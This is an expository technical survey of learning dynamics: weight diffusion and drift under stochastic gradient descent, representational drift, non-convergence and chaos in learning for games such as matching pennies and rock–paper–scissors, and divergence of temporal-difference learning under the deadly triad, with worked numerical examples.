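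In nearly flat directions, the variance at first grows by about η²d per step, as in a random walk. But the slope noise d is usually small there, because it is roughly proportional to the curvature λ, with d ≈ γλ and about the same constant γ in all directions. Ignashin and colleagues suggest that this is because the training examples that make the loss curve along a direction also give it a slope in that direction. An example whose loss does not depend on a weight contributes neither slope nor curvature.

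The weights therefore spread slowly along each flat direction, but a network has many such directions. Suppose η = 0.01 and γ = 1, and a network has 100 sharp directions with λ = 10 and a million nearly flat ones with λ = 0.001. The table shows each group's contribution to the average squared distance from the minimum, ignoring variations in curvature.

| Steps | 100 sharp directions | 1,000,000 nearly flat directions |
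|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 99 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 906 |
| 100,000 | 0.5 | 4,320 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 5,000 |

Almost all of the distance comes from the flat directions. The distance grows with an exponent of 0.96 between 1,000 and 10,000 steps, and 0.68 between 10,000 and 100,000. No single direction behaves unusually. An exponent below 1 can mean that some directions have settled and others have not. When curvatures vary widely, this transition can take so many steps that it looks like a power law.

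*Optimization on multifractal loss landscapes* instead attributes the changing exponents to the shape of the loss, which has structure at many scales. It argues that models that only replace the noise with a heavier-tailed kind may not explain why the exponents change during training. A wide range of curvatures can also make the exponent fall over time, but does not produce an exponent above 1 on its own.

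The direct evidence for spreading in flat directions comes from very small models. Ignashin and colleagues ran a 386-weight classifier of handwritten digits 1,000 times from the same point. They also used a 960-weight language model whose task was to shift each letter by one place in the alphabet. In both models, most curvatures were close to zero or slightly negative, and the variance grew steadily in the flat directions but levelled off in the sharp ones. They could measure only the sharp directions in the larger language model, so diffusion along flat valleys in networks of realistic size is still an extrapolation from these tests.

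Their theory also assumes that each minibatch is a fresh random draw from the whole dataset. Ordinary training shuffles the data and uses each example once per epoch. When Ignashin and colleagues trained the digit classifier this way, the spread between runs fell sharply, while the average path hardly changed. This is probably because the minibatch errors in one epoch add up to zero if the weights barely move during it, so later steps undo most of the wandering from earlier ones. In ordinary training, the walk along flat directions is probably much slower than η²d per step.

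### Does the motion have a direction?

Kunin and colleagues attribute the growing distance to many oscillations. Their theory includes momentum, which makes each weight behave like a ball on a spring with friction and random kicks. The curvature sets the stiffness of the spring, so different directions oscillate at different rates. With the common momentum setting of 0.9, a direction with ηλ = 0.1 completes an oscillation in about 20 steps, and one with ηλ = 0.01 takes about 71. Below ηλ = 0.0026, friction prevents oscillation and the weight returns slowly. Because the oscillations are out of step, they don't cancel in the total distance, which keeps growing while slower directions are still moving away from the start.

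Momentum also helps explain exponents above 1. It carries 90% of each step into the next, so successive steps reinforce one another for about ten steps before the restoring force reverses the weight's direction.

Kunin and colleagues tested their theory by resuming the training of a ResNet-18, a common image network, with various learning rates, batch sizes and momentum settings. The measured step lengths agreed well with the theory. This supports the theory's description of the noise but is weaker evidence about the direction of movement, because a random walk and a straight path can have steps of the same length.

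On this account, the weights eventually stop spreading along any direction with positive curvature. Ignashin and colleagues differ mainly in emphasizing that the nearly flat directions have not settled within the observed time, so for practical purposes the weights diffuse along them. Ten epochs of ImageNet are too few to distinguish the two accounts, because they amount to about 50,000 steps at 256 images per step, and a direction with ηλ = 0.000001 takes a million steps to settle.

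A third view is that noise slowly drives the weights towards flatter parts of the valley. The mechanism is almost the same as self-stabilisation in training without noise, with random fluctuations in place of the regular oscillation. Take the two-weight valley from the previous section, but make its floor level:

L = ½yx²

The loss ½yx² is the same at every point with x = 0, and y is the curvature across this valley. With a learning rate η = 0.01, gradient noise of variance 1 in x, and y = 1, the average of x² settles at about 0.005. The gradient with respect to y is ½x², which is never negative, so no step raises y, and at first each step lowers it by 0.000025 on average. The distribution of x settles within a few hundred steps, but y takes about 15,000 steps to fall from 1 to 0.5. The rate at which y falls is proportional to η².

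Zhiyuan Li, Tianhao Wang and Sanjeev Arora generalised this argument in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (2021). They proved that when the learning rate η is very small, the weights move along a valley of equally good solutions over a number of steps proportional to 1/η², and that this motion generally has a random part and a directed part. If the noise comes from random errors in the training labels, the random part disappears and the weights move steadily towards lower total curvature.

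Random wandering and directed drift can therefore happen together. If noise of variance 1 also acted along the valley in the example, and the push towards flatter ground stayed at 0.000025 per step, the distance covered by the drift would exceed the typical distance wandered only after about 160,000 steps.

Noise can also create a restoring force along a flat valley. Ziyin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, studied networks whose weights can change continuously in some way without changing the loss. If a model's output is uvx, for instance, doubling u and halving v leaves the output unchanged. They proved that for a broad class of such symmetries, gradient noise moves the weights systematically along the flat direction to a single point, wherever they started.

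The model with two weights shows how this works. If g is the minibatch gradient with respect to the product uv, the updates are

u(t+1) = u − ηgv

v(t+1) = v − ηgu

and after a little algebra

u(t+1)² − v(t+1)² = (1 − η²g²)(u² − v²)

Without noise, g is zero at the minimum and the difference u² − v² stays constant. With noise, the difference shrinks at every step, whatever the sign of g. If η = 0.01 and g² averages 1, it falls to 37% of its original size in 10,000 steps. If uv = 1 fits the data best and the inputs have variance 1, a run that starts at u = 2 and v = 0.5 ends with both near 1. The curvature across the valley, u² + v², falls from 4.25 to 2, its lowest value anywhere on the valley floor. In larger networks, the end point is where the noise from the different layers balances. Ziyin and colleagues use the same mechanism to explain why training sometimes makes the loss sharper.

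It is hard to choose between these accounts from the total distance alone. A directed movement that keeps its direction must eventually push the exponent towards 2. The exponents below 1 late in training, and the confined walk that Wilam measured in a code model, suggest that no such movement dominated the distance in those runs, but one could still have been present. In the table above, the flat directions contribute 4,320 to the squared distance after 100,000 steps, so a directed movement of length 1, which adds only 1, would be too small to notice.

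The theories of Kunin and of Ignashin don't rule out drift toward flatter regions either, because both approximate the loss by a quadratic, which has no flatter region for the weights to move to. The proof of Li, Wang and Arora allows the curvature to vary, but it holds only for a vanishing learning rate and very long times. At a learning rate of 0.001, the relevant number of steps is on the order of a million. A more informative experiment would start many runs from the same weights and average their positions, which removes the random movement and keeps any directed movement. Tracking the curvature while the training loss stays level would show whether the directed movement leads to flatter regions.

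Noise can also carry the weights over a barrier into another valley. In *Power-Law Escape Rate of SGD*, Mori, Ziyin and colleagues calculated how often this happens with squared-error loss, where the noise gets weaker as the loss falls. Earlier formulas, borrowed from physics, used the difference between the loss at the top of the barrier and the loss at the minimum, but the new formula uses their ratio. Climbing from 0.01 to 0.10 and climbing from 1.01 to 1.10 both raise the loss by 0.09, but the ratio is 10 in the first case and 1.09 in the second, so escape from the lower minimum is much rarer. The rate also depends strongly on the number and size of the few largest curvatures. This gives noisy training another bias towards flat minima, through occasional jumps between valleys instead of a slow slide along one.

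### Representations that change while the output stays the same

Kunin's networks kept their performance while their weights moved, but a steady score does not show whether their answers to individual images changed. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, analysed a network simple enough to settle the question. It has two layers and no activation functions, and it learns to reproduce its input. It trains on one example at a time, and the loss includes a small penalty on large weights. The activity of its hidden layer is its internal representation of the input.

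Rotating all the representations leaves the output unchanged if the second layer rotates with them. Suppose a network has two inputs, A and B, and two hidden units. At first A activates only the first unit and B only the second. After a quarter turn, A activates only the second unit, B activates only the first with a negative sign, and the second layer has adjusted to match. The network reproduces both inputs as well as before. Since this holds for every rotation, the best weight settings form a continuous surface.

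If noise pushes the weights off this surface, a restoring force brings them back, so the variance of their distance from it settles. No force returns them to a particular place on the surface, so they move along it in a random walk. Training examples don't push the weights along the surface when they are exactly on it. Once noise has pushed them off, the following examples push them slightly along it, in proportion to their distance from it.

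This makes the walk very sensitive to the learning rate η. The squared distance from the surface is proportional to η, and the squared length of a sideways step is proportional to that squared distance times η². The variance along the surface therefore grows at a rate proportional to η³, so halving the learning rate slows the growth eightfold. In a flat direction with fixed slope noise, halving it would slow the growth only fourfold.

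The drift also requires the penalty on large weights. Without it, the network could copy every input perfectly, each example would have zero gradient, and the weights would stop. The penalty keeps the outputs slightly too small, and different examples change the weights by different amounts. For η = 0.01, a penalty coefficient of 0.1 and bell-curve inputs with variance 1, the formulas give representations with a length of about 0.95 that fluctuates by about 0.007, but their direction can turn through any angle.

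Pashakhanloo and Koulakov checked their calculations with simulations. They also found that the representation of an input drifts more slowly if that input appears more often. Neuroscientists have recorded representational drift in several brain areas, including the hippocampus and the visual system. In the piriform cortex, which processes smells, the response to an odour gradually became less similar to its earlier form over several days, although the animals could still identify the odour. As in the networks, responses to familiar odours changed more slowly. Brains may drift for a different reason, though, because other models produce a similar random walk from noise in the synapses, without sampling examples.

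*Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (Pashakhanloo, 2025) identified inputs that the network has learned to ignore as another source of noise. These inputs have no lasting effect on the output, but each one still causes a small update, and the updates gradually rotate the representations of the relevant inputs. Drift sped up as the irrelevant inputs varied more strongly or in more dimensions. The effect appeared in networks trained by stochastic gradient descent and under Hebbian rules, which strengthen connections between units that are active together. Two networks that perform the same task equally well can therefore drift at different rates if their irrelevant inputs differ.

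Drift of this kind matters to anyone who reads the hidden layer directly. Researchers often do this with a probe, a small classifier trained to detect some property from a network's internal activity. In the example with two inputs, a probe trained before the quarter turn would afterwards mistake A for B, although the network's output had not changed. Averaging the weights can also fail, because the average of the weights before and after the quarter turn lies off the surface. A network with those average weights would produce outputs half as large as they should be. Averaging is safe only over periods in which the representation has barely turned.

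In this linear network the redundancy is exact, so the output stays the same for every input. Real networks also have directions that are flat only for the kind of data they train on. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ both have a variance of about 1 but typically differ by only 0.06. The training loss then depends strongly on the sum of the weights (curvature 2) and very weakly on their difference (curvature 0.002). If the labels contain random errors of variance 1 and η = 0.01, the weights eventually fluctuate with the same spread, about 0.07, along both directions. Reaching that spread takes roughly 50 steps along the sum direction and roughly 50,000 along the difference direction.

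The prediction fluctuates by about 0.1 for both the familiar input x₁ = x₂ = 1 and the unusual input x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1, but a thousand times more slowly for the unusual one. On typical training inputs, the slow movement changes the prediction by only about 0.003, so it would be hard to detect with a test set drawn from the same data.

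## Two learners playing matching pennies

In the cases so far, one system learned from a fixed set of data. When two systems learn from each other, every update by one changes the problem the other is solving. Their behaviour can then cycle for ever, even if each improves its own position at every step and nothing is random.

Matching pennies is about the smallest game that shows this. Two players each show one side of a coin. The matcher wins a point from the mismatcher if the sides match and loses one to the mismatcher if they differ. The game is zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is always the other's loss.

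A player who always shows heads is easy to beat, so it is better to randomise. A mixed strategy gives each action a probability. Let p be the probability that the matcher shows heads, and q the probability that the mismatcher does. The matcher wins (2p − 1)(2q − 1) points per round on average. If p is 0.8, the mismatcher can win an average of 0.6 points per round by always showing tails. If p is ½, the mismatcher averages zero points per round whatever it does.

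The pair p = q = ½ is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one. His theorem does not establish whether players who start elsewhere will reach an equilibrium by learning.

### Circling the equilibrium

Suppose both players adjust continuously. Under the replicator dynamics, a standard model from evolutionary biology, the probability of an action grows in proportion to its present size and to its advantage over the player's average payoff. In matching pennies this gives

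dp/dt = 2p(1 − p)(2q − 1)

dq/dt = −2q(1 − q)(2p − 1)

If the matcher starts at p = 0.8 and the mismatcher at q = 0.5, the matcher plays heads too often, so the mismatcher moves towards tails. This draws the matcher towards tails too, and p falls to 0.5 just as q reaches 0.2. The matcher continues towards tails, the mismatcher turns back towards heads, and eventually both return to where they started. The product p(1 − p)q(1 − q) stays at 0.04 throughout, so the players never reach the equilibrium, where it is 0.0625.

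Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, proved a much more general result for a family of rules called follow the regularised leader, which includes the replicator dynamics. Under these rules, each player keeps a running score of what every action would have earned so far and favours the actions with the highest scores. A penalty term stops the strategy from jumping straight to the highest-scoring action.

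Their theorem covers two-player zero-sum games with an equilibrium in which every action has positive probability. In these games a quantity G stays constant, where G adds up a kind of distance between each player's strategy and the equilibrium. In matching pennies under the replicator dynamics, G is −½ times the logarithm of the product above. Almost every path is also recurrent, meaning it returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. In matching pennies the path closes into a loop, but in larger games it may never repeat exactly.

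The proof uses the differences between a player's scores. These differences change at a rate that depends only on the opponent's strategy, so a cloud of starting points keeps its volume as it moves through the space of score differences. Because G is constant, the cloud also stays within bounds. A region that moves within a bounded space without shrinking must eventually overlap its earlier positions. Henri Poincaré used this idea to prove a recurrence theorem in 1890.

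A small push moves the players onto a neighbouring loop, where they stay, because nothing pulls them back to the old loop or towards the equilibrium. The loops are therefore not attractors. The result also holds when the players use different penalties, and in networks of players where each pair plays a zero-sum game.

Games where some actions are not part of any equilibrium are an exception. The players gradually abandon those actions and then circle among the others. They settle only if the game has a single, pure equilibrium, in which each player always takes the same action.

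### Steps of finite size

Computers learn in separate steps, and this changes the outcome. Write x for 2q − 1 and y for 2p − 1, so that the matcher's payoff is xy and the equilibrium is at x = y = 0. The mismatcher chooses x to make xy small, and the matcher chooses y to make it large. If both take a gradient step at the same time, the updates are

x(t+1) = x(t) − ηy(t)

y(t+1) = y(t) + ηx(t)

Each step is at right angles to the line from the equilibrium to the current position, so by Pythagoras's theorem it multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 + η². With η = 0.1, the players circle the equilibrium about once every 63 steps, and after 100 steps they are 1.64 times as far from it as at the start.

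No learning rate, however small, leads to convergence here, whereas any small enough rate did on the parabola in the background section. Halving η and doubling the number of steps reduces the growth from 1.64-fold to 1.28-fold, but the path still spirals outwards. In matching pennies itself, x and y must stay between −1 and 1, so the spiral can grow only until it reaches those limits.

*A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) works through this example because it is a simplified version of a real training problem. In a generative adversarial network, a generator learns to produce fake images while a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones, each training against the other. Training often oscillates, and the xy example shows that this can happen without noise.

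If the players move in turn, so that the matcher responds to the mismatcher's new x, the path neither grows nor shrinks in the long run. The quantity x² + y² − ηxy stays exactly constant, so the players' strategies move around a slightly squashed circle.

The extragradient method, which Korpelevich published in 1976, makes the path converge. Each player takes a trial step, computes the gradient at the trial position, then goes back and uses that gradient for the real step:

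x(t+1) = x(t) − η(y(t) + ηx(t))

y(t+1) = y(t) + η(x(t) − ηy(t))

Looking ahead adds the terms −η²x and −η²y, which pull the players towards the equilibrium. The plain rule has no such pull. Each step now multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 − η² + η⁴, which is below 1 whenever η is between 0 and 1. With η = 0.1, the distance shrinks to 0.61 of its starting value in 100 steps.

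Computing a second gradient at each step doubles the computation. Optimistic gradient methods avoid this by estimating the next gradient as twice the current gradient minus the previous one, then stepping along that estimate. On the xy example, they converge almost as fast as extragradient. *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games* (2019) credits Liang and Stokes with proving that they converge at an exponential rate on games of this type.

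The table shows runs that start at x = 1 and y = 0, with η = 0.1 and no limits on x and y. "Average" is the distance between the equilibrium and the average of all positions so far.

| Steps | Simultaneous | Simultaneous, average | In turn | In turn, average | Extragradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.64 | 0.26 | 1.02 | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 145 | 1.44 | 0.98 | 0.005 | 0.007 |

### Average play and actual play

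When the players move in turn, they keep circling the equilibrium at a distance of about 1, but their average position converges to it because positions on opposite sides of the circle cancel. When they move simultaneously, they spiral outward too fast for the average to converge. As Gidel and colleagues point out, averaging helps only if the path stays bounded.

In continuous time the cancellation is exact. The first replicator equation can be rewritten as

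d/dt ln(p / (1 − p)) = 2(2q − 1)

After a full loop, p returns to its starting value, so the left side adds up to zero. The average of q over the loop is therefore exactly ½, whatever the loop's size.

A more general argument uses regret, which is how much less a player earns per round, on average, than the best single fixed strategy would have earned against the same opponent. Suppose each player's regret is at most ε. Then the matcher's best fixed strategy against the mismatcher's average strategy earns at most ε more than the matcher actually averaged, and the same holds for the mismatcher. Because the game is zero-sum, the players' actual earnings cancel when these two bounds are added. If both players used their average strategies, the amounts each could gain by switching alone would therefore add up to at most 2ε.

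Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that in continuous time, regret under the family of learning rules they study is at most a constant divided by the elapsed time. For the replicator dynamics with two actions, the constant is ln 2. At time 100, the amounts the two players could gain by deviating against each other's average strategy therefore add up to at most 0.014, even if the players are still on the same wide loop as at the start.

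This argument doesn't require the strategies themselves to settle. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) lists results in which averages converge while play is periodic, recurrent or chaotic. Outside zero-sum games, low regret guarantees only that the record of play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, which can include cases where the players use only actions that are always worse than some alternative.

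Anyone who interacts with the system faces its current strategy. On the loop above, the matcher's average strategy can't be exploited, but an opponent who arrives when p is 0.8 can win 0.6 points per round. Testing the average strategy would not reveal this, and neither would testing the system when p happened to be close to ½.

A developer can still deploy the average strategy by storing past versions of the player and drawing one at random for each game. If the player is a neural network, averaging the weights of those versions is not a substitute, because the resulting network does not generally play the average strategy.

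### What no learning rule can do

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, showed that no smooth, continuous-time, uncoupled learning rule can reach equilibrium in every game. A rule is uncoupled if each player reacts to its own payoffs and everyone's current strategies, but not to the other players' payoffs. Most natural learning rules are uncoupled.

One of their examples has three players with two actions each. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. The only equilibrium is for everyone to choose at random with probability ½. Suppose players 2 and 3 are at ½ and player 1 is at 0.51. These probabilities would be the equilibrium of a slightly different game in which only player 3's payoffs have changed. Player 1 doesn't know player 3's payoffs, so it cannot tell the two games apart. A rule that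 leads to equilibrium in both games must therefore leave player 1 at 0.51.

No player's own displacement pulls it back towards the equilibrium, so the growth rates of small displacements around the equilibrium add up to zero. They therefore cannot all be negative, as they would have to be for the kind of stability that Hart and Mas-Colell require. The argument fails in two-player zero-sum games, because each player can infer the other's payoffs from its own.

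Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, dropped the restriction on what players know. They allowed any deterministic, memoryless rule that moves the players continuously from their current strategies to the next ones and stays put at every Nash equilibrium. They proved that in some games, every such rule fails to converge to the equilibria from some starting points.

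The example is a game related to rock–paper–scissors, with two players and three actions each. Its equilibria form a closed loop in the four-dimensional space of strategies. The proof is topological. Because the loop has a hole and the space of strategies does not, no continuous flow can draw the whole space steadily onto the loop.

The theorem depends on a strict definition of convergence, in which some quantity must fall along every path outside the equilibria and be constant on each connected set of equilibria. This excludes some systems in which every path ends at an equilibrium. Suppose every point on a disc moves straight up until it hits the rim, where it stops. The rim is a connected set of equilibria, so the quantity must be constant along it. A path from just above the bottom to the top then starts and ends at nearly the same value, so the quantity cannot have fallen steadily. In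 practice, tiny errors could nudge the system along the rim from the top back to the bottom and send it round again.

Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *Nash-convergence of Game Dynamics and Complexity*, note that under some rules, every path in the example game ends at an equilibrium. The theorem instead rules out convergence that is robust against arbitrarily small errors.

The game is also degenerate, meaning that its loop of equilibria depends on numerical coincidences in the payoffs. Almost all games have separate equilibria, and for these a convergent rule is easy to describe: it moves straight towards a chosen equilibrium, slowing to a stop at any other on the way. Using such a rule requires finding the equilibrium in advance, and nobody has an efficient general method for that. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that every convergent rule for these games is similarly hard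 to compute. They proved this for three families of rules, under standard assumptions about which problems computers can solve quickly.

The obstacle remains even if the players only need to reach an approximate equilibrium. Milionis and colleagues found games, including non-degenerate ones, in which no rule converges, in their sense, to the set of strategies where each player is within a small fixed amount of its best payoff. In their 2022 version, this amount can be up to about 0.09 when payoffs run from 0 to 1. This version of the theorem assumes that the players stop at every approximate equilibrium.

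The theorem does not apply to random rules. Players who keep jumping to random strategies will eventually land near an equilibrium, though this can take exponentially long. Hart and Mas-Colell, who proved the theorem, showed in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* that players can also reach equilibrium by combining random experiments with some memory. If a game has a pure equilibrium, remembering the last two rounds is enough.

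### How often learning fails in random games

An impossibility theorem can be proved with a single game in which learning fails to converge, so it doesn't show how common failure is. To find out, Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer generated two-player games at random in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games* (2019). In their main test they drew 1,000 games with 20 actions per player and independent, normally distributed payoffs. They ran six learning algorithms on each game from 100 starting points.

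The algorithms are models of how people or animals learn, most of them backed by laboratory experiments:

- Reinforcement learning repeats actions that have paid well.
- Fictitious play responds to the opponent's whole past record.
- The replicator dynamics is the model described above.
- Experience-weighted attraction combines the payoffs a player received with those it missed.
- A noisy version of the same rule updates after single, randomly drawn actions.
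- A "level-k" version tries to anticipate the opponent's next move.

Pangallo and colleagues' predictor uses none of these details. In it, the players take turns, each choosing the best reply to the other's last action, and end up either at a pure equilibrium or in a cycle. Matching pennies has only a cycle, in which the mismatcher switches to tails, the matcher follows, the mismatcher switches back to heads, and the matcher follows again. For each game, the researchers divided the number of actions per player that belong to such cycles by that same number plus the number of pure equilibria. A game with one pure equilibrium and one cycle of two actions per player scores 2/3.

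This share predicted how often learning failed to converge, with an R² of 0.78 for fictitious play and about 0.84 for the other five algorithms (1 would be a perfect fit). These figures describe averages over games with the same pattern of cycles and equilibria, so predictions for a single game would be less accurate. Even in games with no cycles and a single pure equilibrium, learning typically failed to converge in about 35% of runs, partly because players can get trapped in a cycle of replies that are better than their current action but not the best.

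Cycles become more common as games get larger and more competitive. With two actions each and unrelated payoffs, about 85% of games had no best-reply cycle. That share fell to 2.7% with ten actions and a correlation of −0.7 between the players' payoffs. Fictitious play often converges in large competitive games where the other algorithms rarely do.

Real games are not drawn at random, and an auction designer, for example, can choose rules under which bidders' learning settles down. But when nobody has designed the game for stability and the players have many options and opposed interests, these results imply that ordinary learning rules will probably not converge.

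### Chaos in rock–paper–scissors

With two actions per player, the state of continuous-time learning is a point in a plane. Paths of a deterministic rule cannot cross, so in a plane they can cycle but cannot be chaotic. Rock–paper–scissors has three actions, so each player has two free probabilities and the state has four dimensions, which is enough for chaos. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2025), in *On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics*, credit Sato and colleagues with showing that two players who follow the replicator dynamics in a zero-sum version of the game can behave chaotically.

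Each player's probabilities rise and fall irregularly, and an observer might blame random exploration or noisy data, although the rule contains no randomness. The averages still converge, as they do in matching pennies, so an observer could not detect the chaos from the long-run frequencies of rock, paper and scissors.

The learning rule, as well as the game, affects whether chaos appears. In one three-action game that Pangallo and colleagues examined, experience-weighted attraction ended in chaos from every starting point they tried. In the same game, reinforcement learning settled into a regular cycle, and fictitious play stayed within 0.03 of the equilibrium probabilities.

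*Poincaré-Bendixson Limit Sets in Multi-Agent Learning* (Czechowski and Piliouras, 2022) identifies a large class of games in which continuous-time learning may cycle but cannot become chaotic. In these games, each player has two actions and payoffs that depend on at most one other player, and there can be any number of players. The three-player game of Hart and Mas-Colell belongs to this class.

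Large steps can produce chaos even in games where continuous learning always converges. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos studied a population that chooses between two options, each of which gets worse as more people choose it, like two roads between the same towns. Under exponential weights, a common discrete version of the replicator dynamics, chaos appears once the step size is large enough, unless crowding affects both options equally. The population overshoots, as on the parabola, because so many people leave the crowded road at once that they crowd the other. A biological model with the same continuous-time limit converges at every step size, so you can't predict how a discrete learner will behave from the limit alone.

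### Making actual play converge

The impossibility results are about learning rules that must work in every game, but self-play training often involves only zero-sum games. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* (Cai, Farina and colleagues, 2024) lists Go, poker, Stratego and the alignment of language models among the uses of self-play. In zero-sum games, several learning rules bring actual play to equilibrium. Researchers call this last-iterate convergence because it concerns the latest strategy rather than the average.

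The speed of convergence depends on how quickly past payoffs stop affecting a rule's choices. Cai and colleagues compared the optimistic gradient method with optimistic multiplicative weights, which bases its strategy on the total of all past payoffs. Under the gradient method, the players' possible gains from deviating fall at least as fast as 1/√T after T rounds, up to a factor that depends on the size of the game. Optimistic multiplicative weights has no such guarantee. Cai and colleagues constructed games with two actions per player in which one player's equilibrium strategy is to choose its first action with probability 1/(1 + δ), where δ is small. On the way to equilibrium, this player builds up a long record in favour of that action. When the opponent reaches its own equilibrium strategy, the record keeps the player from adjusting, and the opponent moves past the equilibrium. The players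 can still be far from equilibrium after 1/δ rounds, and δ can be arbitrarily small.

Both rules eventually converge, and multiplicative weights has the better regret guarantees. A rule can therefore perform well on average without settling quickly, and a developer may have to choose between the two. Cai and colleagues also note that in large games such as poker, forgetful methods work best in practice.

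Learning is harder when a player sees only its own payoffs, a setting called bandit feedback. *The Harder Path* (2026) proves that, in this setting, actual play cannot be guaranteed to approach equilibrium faster than T^(−1/4), where T is the number of rounds, while average play can achieve T^(−1/2). Ignoring constants, the error after 10,000 rounds would be 0.1 for actual play and 0.01 for average play.

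In matching pennies, the closer one player gets to equilibrium, the more rounds the other needs to learn which action is better. If the matcher plays heads with probability 0.51, the mismatcher's two actions differ in value by only 0.04 points, while each round's result is plus or minus 1. The mismatcher must play about 10,000 rounds before that difference is twice its sampling error.

The penalty disappears when players can also see what the opponent did, as Hait, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games*. Their algorithm seldom changes its strategy, and when it does, it solves an estimated version of the game. Actual play converges to equilibrium at close to the T^(−1/2) rate.

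Another approach is to play the average strategy. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^{-1/4}) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) builds on a method that Cai and colleagues introduced in 2025. An ordinary learning algorithm runs in the background and may keep circling. The player uses a strategy close to the running average of the algorithm's outputs and feeds the resulting payoffs back to the algorithm. Because the average converges, the strategy the player actually uses converges too.

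*Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks* (2026) obtains convergence of actual play in zero-sum games from a rule that goes back to Nash's 1950 proof. Biggar and colleagues say the same rule can cycle in other games. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (2026) extends fast convergence to harmonic games, in which the players' interests conflict. Even for two-player zero-sum games, the best achievable speed of convergence is not yet fully understood, according to *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026).

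Most of these guarantees assume that each player's payoff is linear in its own strategy, as in matching pennies. Two neural networks that train against each other do not meet this assumption, and Gidel and colleagues point out that the game between the networks may not have a pure equilibrium. Extrapolation and averaging can still help. When Gidel and colleagues added them to the training of an adversarial image generator on CIFAR-10, two standard measures of image quality improved by 4% to 6% over an earlier system.

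## Reinforcement learning: value estimates that diverge and policies that keep changing

A single learner can also change its own problem. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, and learns from the rewards it receives. Its policy is the rule that selects an action in each state, or situation in the environment, such as a position in the game. Learning changes the policy and the estimates behind it. When the policy changes, the agent visits different states, which changes the data for later updates.

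Many methods choose actions by estimating values. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from there, with a reward k steps away multiplied by γ^k. The discount factor γ is usually slightly below 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its size.

### Learning an estimate from another estimate

An agent could play each game to the end, add up the rewards and use the total to correct its estimates. Temporal-difference learning corrects them after every step instead. If the agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives the reward r, the update is

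V(s) ← V(s) + η(r + γV(s′) − V(s))

where V is the estimated value and η is again the learning rate, which most texts in this field write as α. The target r + γV(s′) itself contains an estimate. Researchers call this bootstrapping.

If the agent keeps a table with a separate entry for each state, bootstrapping doesn't make the estimates diverge. Suppose no entry is off by more than D. The error in a target comes only from V(s′), which is multiplied by γ, so the average target is off by at most γD. Replacing every entry with its average target therefore multiplies the largest error by at most γ, and after 100 rounds at γ = 0.99, at most 37% of it remains. The estimates also converge with smaller, noisy steps if the agent keeps visiting every state and the learning rate falls as Robbins and Monro require.

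### Two states and one weight

Most real problems have too many states for a table, so the agent computes its estimates from a smaller set of shared weights. The smallest example that goes wrong has two states and one weight w. The first state's estimated value is w and the second's is 2w. The first state always leads to the second, where the episode ends. There are no rewards, so both true values are zero and w = 0 is exactly right.

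Suppose the agent updates only at the first state. The target is 2γw, so

w ← w + η(2γw − w) = [1 + η(2γ − 1)]w

With η = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, each update multiplies w by 1.098, and 100 updates multiply it by about 11,500. The estimates diverge because raising the first one towards its target raises the target almost twice as much. A smaller learning rate only delays the divergence. At η = 0.01, w grows about 17,000-fold in 1,000 updates. The correct answer is a fixed point, but it is unstable whenever γ is above ½.

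Divergence here needs three ingredients together, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook calls the deadly triad:

- **Function approximation**, meaning that states share weights. With a table that starts at 1 and 2, the first entry would rise to 1.98 and stop.
- **Bootstrapping.** If the target were the actual total reward, which is zero, each update would multiply w by 0.9.
- **Off-policy data**, meaning that the agent updates states in different proportions from those in which its policy visits them. Here the policy visits the second state as often as the first. An update there multiplies w by 0.6, so one update at each state would multiply it by 0.66. At this learning rate, w diverges only if the second state gets fewer than about one update for every 5.5 at the first.

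Updating all states equally often does not always prevent divergence, as Leemon Baird showed in 1995 with a larger example. In its best-known version, seven states share eight weights, all rewards are zero, and some settings of the weights give every state its correct value. The policy always moves to the seventh state, but the updates cover all seven equally. The weights diverge at any positive learning rate, even if each update uses exact averages instead of random samples.

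Convergence depends on whether the data match the policy. In 1997 John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy proved that temporal-difference learning converges for a fixed policy if the estimates are linear in the weights and the agent updates states as often as the policy visits them. *Pathologies of Temporal Difference Methods in Approximate Dynamic Programming* (Bertsekas, 2010) credits them among those who clarified what the method computes. The proof averages the error over states, weighted by how often the policy visits them. By this measure, bootstrapping shrinks the error by at least a factor of γ, and fitting the shared weights to the targets cannot undo that. If states appear in the data at different frequencies than under the policy, the fitting step can enlarge the error by more than bootstrapping shrinks it.

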